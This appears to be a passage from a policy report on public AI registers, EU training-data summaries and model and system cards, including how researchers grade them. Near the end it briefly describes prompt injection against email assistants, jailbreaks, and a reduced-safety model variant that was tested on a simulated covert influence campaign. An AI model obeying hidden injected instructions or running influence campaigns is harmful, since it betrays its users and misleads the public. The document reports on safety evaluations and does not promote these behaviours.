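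Some relabelling is reasonable. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from its two deployed uses that had it, both of them versions of Microsoft's Copilot at one of its laboratories. Copilot is a general office assistant and would seldom decide anything about a member of the public. But the change also meant the department no longer had to complete the risk fields for either tool.

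Agencies also relabelled tools under the older definition. DHS first classed 33% of its 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The federal file for that year lists 34 of the department's 183 uses, or 19%, in that category. DHS decided that a real-time translation tool ICE was developing did not affect rights, in part because staff would not use it "alone" for vital material. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised this decision, pointing out that agents would probably still use the tool to explain rights and deadlines to migrants.

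### Why the growth rate is both 70% and 105%

News reports on the 2025 inventory give different growth rates for federal AI use. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings reports 69% and FedScoop nearly 70%. All three use a 2025 total of about 3,600 uses but compare it with different 2024 totals.

On 17 December 2024, the day after the filing deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025 it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Four agencies missing from the earlier list account for the difference of 376 uses: the departments of Justice (240), Transportation (66) and Education (54), and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The 105% figure therefore includes these agencies' late filings as growth in the government's use of AI. Measured against the complete list, the increase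 is 69%.

Even 69% overstates the change. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected changes in reporting, including the addition of research and development uses, rather than a major change in how much AI the agency used. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. The Department of Energy's total has also changed with the reporting rules. It rose in 2023 after OMB clarified what counted as research, fell in 2024, then more than quadrupled to 340 in 2025.

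The total is also a poor measure of how much AI the government is running. In AI Analytics' tabulation, agencies marked 1,040 of the 3,611 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired, and listed no stage for the rest. Tools are also hard to follow from year to year, because OMB lets agencies remove the identification number from the public version. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which fails whenever an agency renames a tool.

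### Canada: 409 entries and very little on the staff who use them

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 organisations. Each entry has fields for the system's name, description, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources, results, developer, vendor and any personal information banks it uses. Das and colleagues counted the answers in the standard fields of every entry, then coded the descriptions by theme.

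They used an existing framework, ADMAPS, for the themes. It divides public-sector algorithms into three aspects: the software's own decision-making, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the staff. The first author coded the entries and refined the codes with the other three, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They also treated omissions as evidence, noting for example when an entry on an operational tool did not mention possible error. They did not calculate how often separate coders would agree, and they give no totals for most of the omissions. The counts from the standard fields are therefore more reliable than the findings about what is missing.

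About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and only a small share are for the public. This can easily mislead readers, because the field records who operates a tool, not whom it affects. The border agency's matching tool is for employees, yet it helps determine which travellers officers stop. Other staff tools in the register help officers review applications to hire temporary foreign workers, or score the risk of packages entering the country.

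The main gaps concern the people operating the software. Medical adjudication and security screening need staff who can interpret an output and recognise when it is wrong, but the entries rarely mention training. Officers formally make the final decision in many systems, but a reader usually cannot tell how they review the output or when they may overrule it. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list covers these matters, so much of the omission is structural. A department that wanted to explain its review process would have to do so in the general description.

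The entries address uncertainty less consistently. Departments described some tools as pilots, such as the legal research program Westlaw Edge, and reported that they were still comparing its output with ordinary work. The entry for a system that verifies identity documents emphasises automation "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't explain how poor images or new kinds of fraud might affect it. Many other entries for tools that classify or summarise material don't mention errors. Das and colleagues read this as presenting AI as reliable equipment rather than as something people might contest. A simpler possible explanation is that a department filling in a box for "results" will naturally write about the benefits it expects.

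The register gives useful information on ownership and procurement. Because the data are in a single structured table, Das and colleagues could calculate that departments built 43% of the systems in-house and bought 38% from outside vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. A member of parliament worried about dependence on foreign suppliers could use those figures. The field for personal information banks is also useful because it links a system to particular government records. A privacy advocate could start with the 21% of systems that use personal information and go through them one at a time, but 24% of entries do not specify what the system uses.

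Canada requires Algorithmic Impact Assessments for automated decision systems. Readers should be able to consult these outside the register, but few are available. Das and colleagues cite a separate count by Western University researchers, who found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

### The Netherlands and Germany: fields for training data and risk

The Dutch standard for algorithm registers has four parts, covering general information, responsible use, how the system works, and metadata. Peljto and colleagues explain that it has no dedicated field for training data, only a free-text box headed *Gegevens* ("data"). A city can use the box to describe the records that a system processes each day, the records that its developer trained it on, or both, without separating them. The city must state in another field whether the system is self-learning, but the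 standard has no follow-up fields for where the training data came from, when they were collected, or whether anyone checked them for bias.

A city can complete the Dutch form without giving the source or dates of a system's training data. This omission matters little for Avola, which applies rules from legislation, but a great deal for a system that learned from past decisions. A city might, for example, train a model on ten years of its own investigations to select welfare claims to investigate. If inspectors concentrated on certain neighbourhoods in those years, the model may learn to do the same. An advocate would need to know the source and dates of the data to raise this problem.

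A standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities, avoids the gap by requiring one field for training data and another for the data a system uses in operation. It also has an optional field on bias. Cities adopt the standard voluntarily, though, and all the answers are free text. Neither standard has a place to attach a model card, which would give specialists the technical detail behind a short public entry.

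Germany has no national register, but Peljto and colleagues audited the two main platforms that publish information on AI systems there. The federal government runs *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI). *Plattform Lernende Systeme* (PLS) covers 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry. The auditors checked both platforms against the 30 fields in a 2025 proposal for a national register, which Lorenz wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The table shows how many fields they marked as fully present on each.

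| Part of the proposed form | Fields | MaKI | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible institution | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| The AI system | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Risks and impact assessments | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Contact details | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 20 |

PLS has none of the risk fields, although the platforms' totals are similar. Each field counts equally, so MaKI loses as much for not showing an institution's logo as for having no field for the risk assessment. MaKI's score also overstates what it discloses, because a mark often means only that the field exists. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the auditors analysed, with no reason given. Its fields on fundamental rights were filled in inconsistently, and the auditors rate them as only partly fulfilled in their notes but give them full marks in their table. A reader looking for the risks of a particular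 federal system will usually find a risk category and little else.

Some completed fields are also hard to interpret. MaKI's field for "AI method" includes "Semantic AI", "Statistical Modeling" and "Information Retrieval", which mix techniques with areas of application. Peljto and colleagues could judge only what the public can see, and they could not tell whether anyone reviews entries before MaKI publishes them. Lorenz's proposal covers data in a single short description and does not separate training data from the data a system uses in operation, so an audit based on it cannot penalise a platform for failing to distinguish them.

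### What stays off the list

The most sensitive systems may have no entry at all. Cath and Jansen criticized the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers for this in 2022. Peljto and colleagues quote them describing the contents as "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI", with welfare fraud detection and predictive policing absent. Cath and Jansen saw these omissions as a political choice, and warned that praising a register merely for existing could produce "ethics theater", a show of oversight with little actual oversight. A resident who read every entry could still be misled about what the city used algorithms for.

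Newer registers have similar gaps. Peljto and colleagues found no systems from Germany's two federal police forces on MaKI, where filing is voluntary, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. Canada's register has no entry under the name Chinook, a widely criticized tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had excluded it or listed it under another name. The register covers 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 departments and agencies, though some of the others may have nothing to declare.

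Legal definitions can exclude a system before anyone considers its risks. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output from the data they receive. The Commission's guidelines on that definition give linear and logistic regression as examples of systems outside it, though a simple regression can score people for fraud or credit. The Commission counts expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, as AI, but acknowledges that no complete list is possible. A register based on a narrow reading of the definition might omit a tool like Avola, even though it helps decide whether people receive benefits.

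The US inventory explicitly excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also report 20 common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and sorting emails, unless a particular use is high-impact. This spares readers thousands of near-identical entries but hides how widely staff use such tools.

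Registers also differ on when a system should be listed. Lorenz would list only systems in operation, partly because she found that just a quarter of MaKI's entries were operational. The Dutch standard allows but does not require entries for planned systems. Others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argue for registration before deployment, so that people can object while an agency can still change its plans.

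US agencies must list AI tools at the planning stage, but they need not complete the fields on testing, impacts and appeals until the tools are fully deployed. Entries can also lag behind events. When DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, an outside expert told FedScoop that one new entry, which listed the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them, was "what a good disclosure looks like". But the entry covered a high-impact tool for immigration interviews that had been operating for a year before the public inventory showed it was in use.

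## What do mandatory training-data summaries reveal?

Mandatory training-data summaries reveal the kinds of data a company used to train a model, but seldom the particular sources. Government registers differ in their fields and purposes, so it is often hard to tell whether a poor entry is the fault of the form or the filer. This is easier to judge with the EU's training-content summaries, because every developer fills in the same template for the same main purpose and risks a fine for ignoring it.

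Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". These aims are in tension because a copyright claim concerns a particular book, article or photograph, which a general summary may not identify.

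### The template

The European Commission published the template for training-data summaries on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish them began, and described it as a "common minimal baseline". The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template's three parts in *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*.

- *General information* covers the developer, the model, the types of content (such as text or images) and the approximate amount of each.
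- *Data sources* covers public datasets, private and licensed datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data, meaning data that another AI model generated.
- *Data processing* covers what the developer did to remove illegal content and to respect opt-outs. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, and the opt-out is that reservation.

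How much detail a developer must give depends on the source of the data. It must name the large public datasets it used but can be much briefer about licensed data. For crawled websites, it must identify its crawlers, describe their behaviour, give the collection period and summarize the top 10% of domain names, with a lighter rule for small companies. The summary covers every stage of training, but not pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

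Open Future, a European think tank, had drafted its own blueprint for the template. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the think tank's categories of data source, but objects that the template uses broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed for the size and make-up of datasets. Because of these ranges, OpenAI could report the amount of text used to train GPT-6 Astra by ticking a box. Slaughter and May found little enthusiasm for the template among developers or rights holders. Some developers feared for their trade secrets, and many rights holders thought the template would not help them enforce their rights.

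### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised a grading system in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study.

They turned the template into 242 questions, or metrics. Each belongs to one of eight sections (seven from the template and one on the document itself) and one of six dimensions of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which is meant to reflect whether people can act on the information.

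An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the points by the question's weight. Giving the versions of the public datasets has a weight of 20, while giving the date the model reached the EU market has a weight of 1. Questions that don't apply don't count, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving the follow-up fields blank. The final percentages become letter grades, with F the lowest.

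Bielik v3 11B Instruct, a Polish model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, scored 88% for transparency, a B+, but 71% for usefulness, a C+. SpeakLeash posted the summary on its website, linked to it from the model card and followed the template's structure. It also used an optional field to explain that the data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. For its public datasets, it referred readers to separate research papers, and the evaluators deducted points because the details were not in the summary. That section scored 74% for completeness. The section on crawled data scored 84% for transparency but only 51% for usefulness because it earned no points for accessibility.

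Bielik's C+ for usefulness depends partly on how its section scores are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores. Bielik's six usefulness scores average 83.5%, which would probably earn a B+, since Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got that grade for transparency with 82.5%. But the published score is 71%, which matches the total points earned divided by the total available. That method gives more weight to Bielik's weak section on crawled data.

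### How many summaries exist

In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries, plus a file on Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press in March, reports that some companies had instead put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* cites Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which listed broad categories such as synthetic data and data the company acquires in the course of its business.

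*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began on 2 August, reported a large increase in the number of summaries assessed. By early December, the count in the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had roughly doubled again.

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
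| January 2026 | 5, including the Phi-4 file | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80, including 16 not yet graded | 46 |

The share of models with a summary hardly changed between August (66%, or 39 of 59) and December (63%, or 80 of 126). Neither percentage is a reliable compliance rate, because the lab counting the summaries has to decide which models need their own. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna and differs little from it, OpenAI may not owe a second summary. The lab acknowledged this in August but planned to treat such models as separate, which increases the number of summaries counted as missing.

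The December list may also be too short. In August the lab could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and named Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies with notable recent models. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since filed summaries. Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu are missing from both the 80 summaries found and the 46 models judged to lack one.

Some of the growth comes from older models. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade, several of them for models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries aren't due until August 2027.

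### Who gets good grades

By early December the lab had graded 64 summaries. Fifteen had a B or better for transparency, and 27 had a D+ or worse for usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
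| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI received a grade above C+ on either measure. OpenAI's six graded summaries all received the same two grades, C+ and D+, although they cover models as different as GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT Images 2.0.

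These companies have far more staff and lawyers than Pleias or SpeakLeash, so a lack of resources can't explain their lower grades. But their training data is also harder to describe. The Swiss AI Initiative marked whole sections of the Apertus summary as not applicable, and Apertus scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. Bria, which makes image models, reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and received a B+ and an A+. A company that crawls the web, trains on its users' conversations and licenses archives has many more chances to lose points.

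Companies can't blame the worst answers on complicated data. Microsoft's Phi-4 file scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft intended the file as the official summary.

### What rights holders cannot do with them

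The publisher of the small newspaper in the first section would have to find the summary before reading it. The law requires developers to publish it in the same context as the model, but the lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. The researchers found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages more or less by accident. Finding the summaries took a lot of manual work even for people who search for these documents professionally, so a publisher could easily conclude that none exists.

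The publisher would then have to work out which model the summary covers. Google issued one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differs significantly. If the newspaper opted out of AI training in early 2025, the publisher would want to know which models Google trained on data collected after that date, and a summary of the whole family may not include that. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

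Most developers disclose that they used Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, but not which version. Common Crawl regularly releases new versions, each with a different set of pages. If the publisher knew the version, it could check whether the newspaper's pages were in it. Finding them would give the publisher a specific question to ask, though it would not prove that the company trained on them, since developers usually filter such data first. The template's opt-out fields don't help much either, because a developer that downloads an archive did not crawl the pages itself.

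For sites the company crawled itself, the publisher needs the domain names to decide whether to seek a licence, object or do nothing. In August the lab had not found any developer that named the websites it had crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary does not identify any of the domains it scraped. Some developers, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block the crawlers or find their visits in the site's records.

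Other answers are too vague to rely on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it filtered anything for that particular model. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point, so readers can't tell how much of the data is more recent.

Developers also rarely explain what they do when a public dataset they used is taken down after a copyright complaint. One example is Books3, a large collection of books that its host removed in 2023. An author whose novel was in Books3 cannot learn from most summaries whether the developer stopped using its copy of the dataset.

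### What a publisher has to prove

The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that rights holders who sue must prove that the developer used their work. The AI Office will not do this for them. This burden can be important in cases such as one in Hungary, where Like Company, which runs several news websites, sued Google for allegedly training Gemini on its articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the law, making this the first case on generative AI to reach that court.

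On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training. One reason given in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) is that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. The Court has not ruled yet and does not have to follow his advice.

A training summary listing domain names might have supplied some of the missing evidence. But the claim concerns Gemini's use of the articles in 2023 and 2024, and Google does not have to publish summaries for models that old until August 2027. Even a complete list would have removed only one obstacle. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar's other reason is that training is not an "online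 use" of a press publication, and Like Company's claim rests on a right that covers only online use.

Szpunar did advise the Court to answer the questions about the chatbot's replies, for which Gemini may retrieve a news article from the web and use it to compose an answer. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, explains in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) that under Szpunar's test the chatbot can infringe the publisher's right if its answers systematically reproduce recognisable wording, so that readers don't need the original. The publisher has the better chance here, but the training summary normally doesn't cover retrieval.

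### How developers and the EU have responded

In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers other than Microsoft whose summaries they had graded. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written. It confirmed the faults the researchers had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The later Apertus v1.5 kept the A+ for usefulness, but its transparency grade fell from A to B+.

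The EU was patient at first. In January, the Commission was willing to impose fines if necessary but was still considering whether the duty already applied to some newer models, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers.

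Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

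By that description, a company with a vague summary could avoid a formal request if it had answered the informal questions. The requests are better suited to finding missing summaries than to improving weak ones. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine, but it can answer the Commission in private, so the newspaper publisher would learn nothing from the answer. The AI Office can also check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and would have grounds to demand a better public version if the developer had not.

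### How far the grades depend on the graders

The AI Office first has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The Commission's wording on domain names is inconsistent, and lawyers have read it differently. The law firm Pinsent Masons said developers must publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data. Slaughter and May, another law firm, said the same duty calls for a narrative description that includes a summary of the top domains. The legal news service MLex reported the confusion in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

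The lab reads the template as requiring specific websites, so it marks down a summary like OpenAI's, which lists kinds of site. If the AI Office accepts a narrative description instead, part of the criticism of OpenAI's summary would apply to the template. The summary would be no more useful to the newspaper publisher, but this report would class the missing detail as a structural omission rather than a reporting one.

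Some of the metrics also require judgements that outsiders can't make. One, with a weight of 20, is whether the developer left out any large public dataset that it used, and another is whether the stated number of tokens is accurate. Researchers could check these for a developer that publishes its training data, but not for OpenAI or Google. The correctness scores of closed models are therefore weak evidence about whether their summaries are true.

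Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory when grading summaries, to reward developers that volunteer more, so a developer can lose points for leaving out something the law doesn't require. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the grading system with developers, regulators or rights holders, the people whose needs the usefulness grade is supposed to reflect.

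I would therefore trust the large gaps more than the small ones.

The gap between an A and a D+ reflects whether a summary names its sources at all, and no plausible change in the weights would close it. A C and a C+ may differ only because of how the researchers weighted a few fields. The main faults don't depend on the scoring, since anyone who opens the summaries can see whether a developer named its crawlers or the version of Common Crawl.

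### California's law

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 3111 of the Civil Code. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including many older models that the EU does not yet cover. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data.

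Some of these requirements are more direct than the EU's, but they do not help the newspaper publisher much. Almost any developer that trains on web pages can truthfully answer that its data include copyrighted material, without identifying whose. The law also sets no template, so developers choose the format and level of detail.

OpenAI has filed under both laws, and its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is much more detailed than its few paragraphs for California. The EU template therefore seems to have produced more information than California's open-ended list, but it still doesn't answer the newspaper publisher's question.

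xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California in federal court in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. The company has nevertheless published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C for both transparency and usefulness.

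## What do model cards and system cards tell a reader?

Model cards and system cards usually describe what a model can do and which tests its developer ran. They contain much less about the training data, how people use the model, and the test conditions. The amount of detail depends heavily on who wrote the document. On Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model, the average card in 2022 was 191 words long. A system card from one of the leading developers can exceed a hundred pages.

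### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of Hugging Face model cards, but it describes the site in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it is now a historical record. It examined 74,970 models and found that 32,111 had a card. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but the counts work out to 42.8%. The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

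The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the sections that existed often contained little information. The researchers' software found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These results were usually single scores for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card around results broken down by group. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to have been written automatically by model-building tools.

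One of Liang's colleagues, a Hugging Face employee, also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Over the next three weeks, weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards the team did not change. Downloads don't show whether the new cards led anyone to a better choice of model.

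Technical sections were common by 2025, at least in a much smaller sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses, meaning tasks the model is not suitable for. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. A supplier of tenant-screening software would find no information about unsuitable uses in about four cards out of ten.

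Liang and colleagues searched every card for keywords, while Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to cover a variety of models and counted even a superficial mention. Their figures therefore do not show that evaluation sections spread from 15% of cards to over 90% in three years.

Larger samples suggest that the gaps remain. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) measured the completeness of 123,013 cards collected in August 2025, all for models linked to a scientific paper. Cards for popular models were more complete, and those for text-generation models, by far the largest group, were slightly less complete than the rest. The paper also cites an analysis of two million models, which found that documentation was getting worse as developers relied on templates and automatically generated text.

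Model cards chosen for their quality or popularity show the same imbalance. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on the site. All ten explained the training or evaluation, but they rarely covered security or privacy.

### How much the leading developers disclose

The best-known scorecard for large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It covers everything a company discloses, not only its model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company adequately disclosed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 40.69.

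The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, produced another 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones, and left nine unchanged. Some became harder to satisfy. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the researchers, down from 14, and companies that did so scored considerably higher than those that did not.

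Part of the fall in scores probably reflects reduced disclosure, not just the new indicators. Every company faced the same new indicators, yet Amazon lost two points and Google six, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They averaged 15% of the available points in that category, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 25% for data on how much people use their models and for what, 26% for the computing power used in training, and 29% for wider impact. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Many of those six publish model cards, and Wan and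 colleagues take this as a sign that the usual documents omit basic information.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capability, but only four published tests of risk when they released the model, and only three showed how well their safeguards worked. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. None of the companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the questions.

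A company's rating also depends heavily on the scorecard. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, one of the highest scores of any developer, in the same month that Wan and colleagues published its score of 14 out of 100. The two teams assessed different models, Grok 4.1 and Grok 3 respectively, and asked different questions. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, subjects on which xAI had published material. Wan and colleagues gave 34 of their 100 points to data, computing and other inputs, and xAI earned at most three of those.

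Mamirov and colleagues had three language models rate documents that a search tool found, at a total cost of less than $3 for 50 models. Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent, which often found material their staff had missed. But it also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so people checked every item. Two people then scored each company separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. This human checking and scoring makes Wan and colleagues' index the safer guide, although neither scorecard measures whether companies' disclosures are true.

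### What a current system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, is a typical recent example from a developer that discloses a lot. In it, Anthropic assesses the model against its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and against the Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote for California's law.

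The card begins with the most serious risks. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the scarce experts needed to design a new one. It also concludes that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's own researchers. It rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Later parts cover hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), answers on subjects such as elections and mental health, and the model's behaviour as an agent, when it uses software on a person's behalf.

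Much of this is useful to a customer. Suppose a company runs an email assistant on Claude Opus 5, is considering an upgrade, and worries mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message that the assistant reads. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. The company can use the card to decide whether to upgrade, but not to compare Claude with a rival's model.

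How far an outsider can check the card varies from one finding to another.

| What Anthropic reports about Opus 5.5 | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| It rarely refuses harmless requests | Largely, because any customer can send such requests and count the refusals |
| As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | Only in part, because Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards that it applies for customers |
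| A variant with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at running a simulated covert influence campaign | No, because customers cannot use that variant |
| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development | No, because the measurements are internal, though Anthropic reports that outside tests agreed |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Readers can follow the reasoning, which Anthropic gives in a separate risk report, but cannot repeat the work |

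The most consequential findings are generally the hardest to check. Outside testers with special access help check them. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic cites tests of AI research ability run by METR, an independent evaluator.

Length is another obstacle. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 ran to about 120 pages, and few customers will read that much before choosing a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, publishes long commentaries on the cards. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through OpenAI's card, skipping the many items that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but hold no surprises. A newcomer would not know which items are routine.

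A short card can take as much work to use as a long one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, refers readers to the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 for most of the company's approach to safety. OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, as information from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers.

### Test results that readers cannot interpret

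Developers can publish many scores and still leave readers unable to interpret them. To address this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, include whether the developer gives a sample question, states how many times it ran the test, describes how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, and compares the result with human experts' results.

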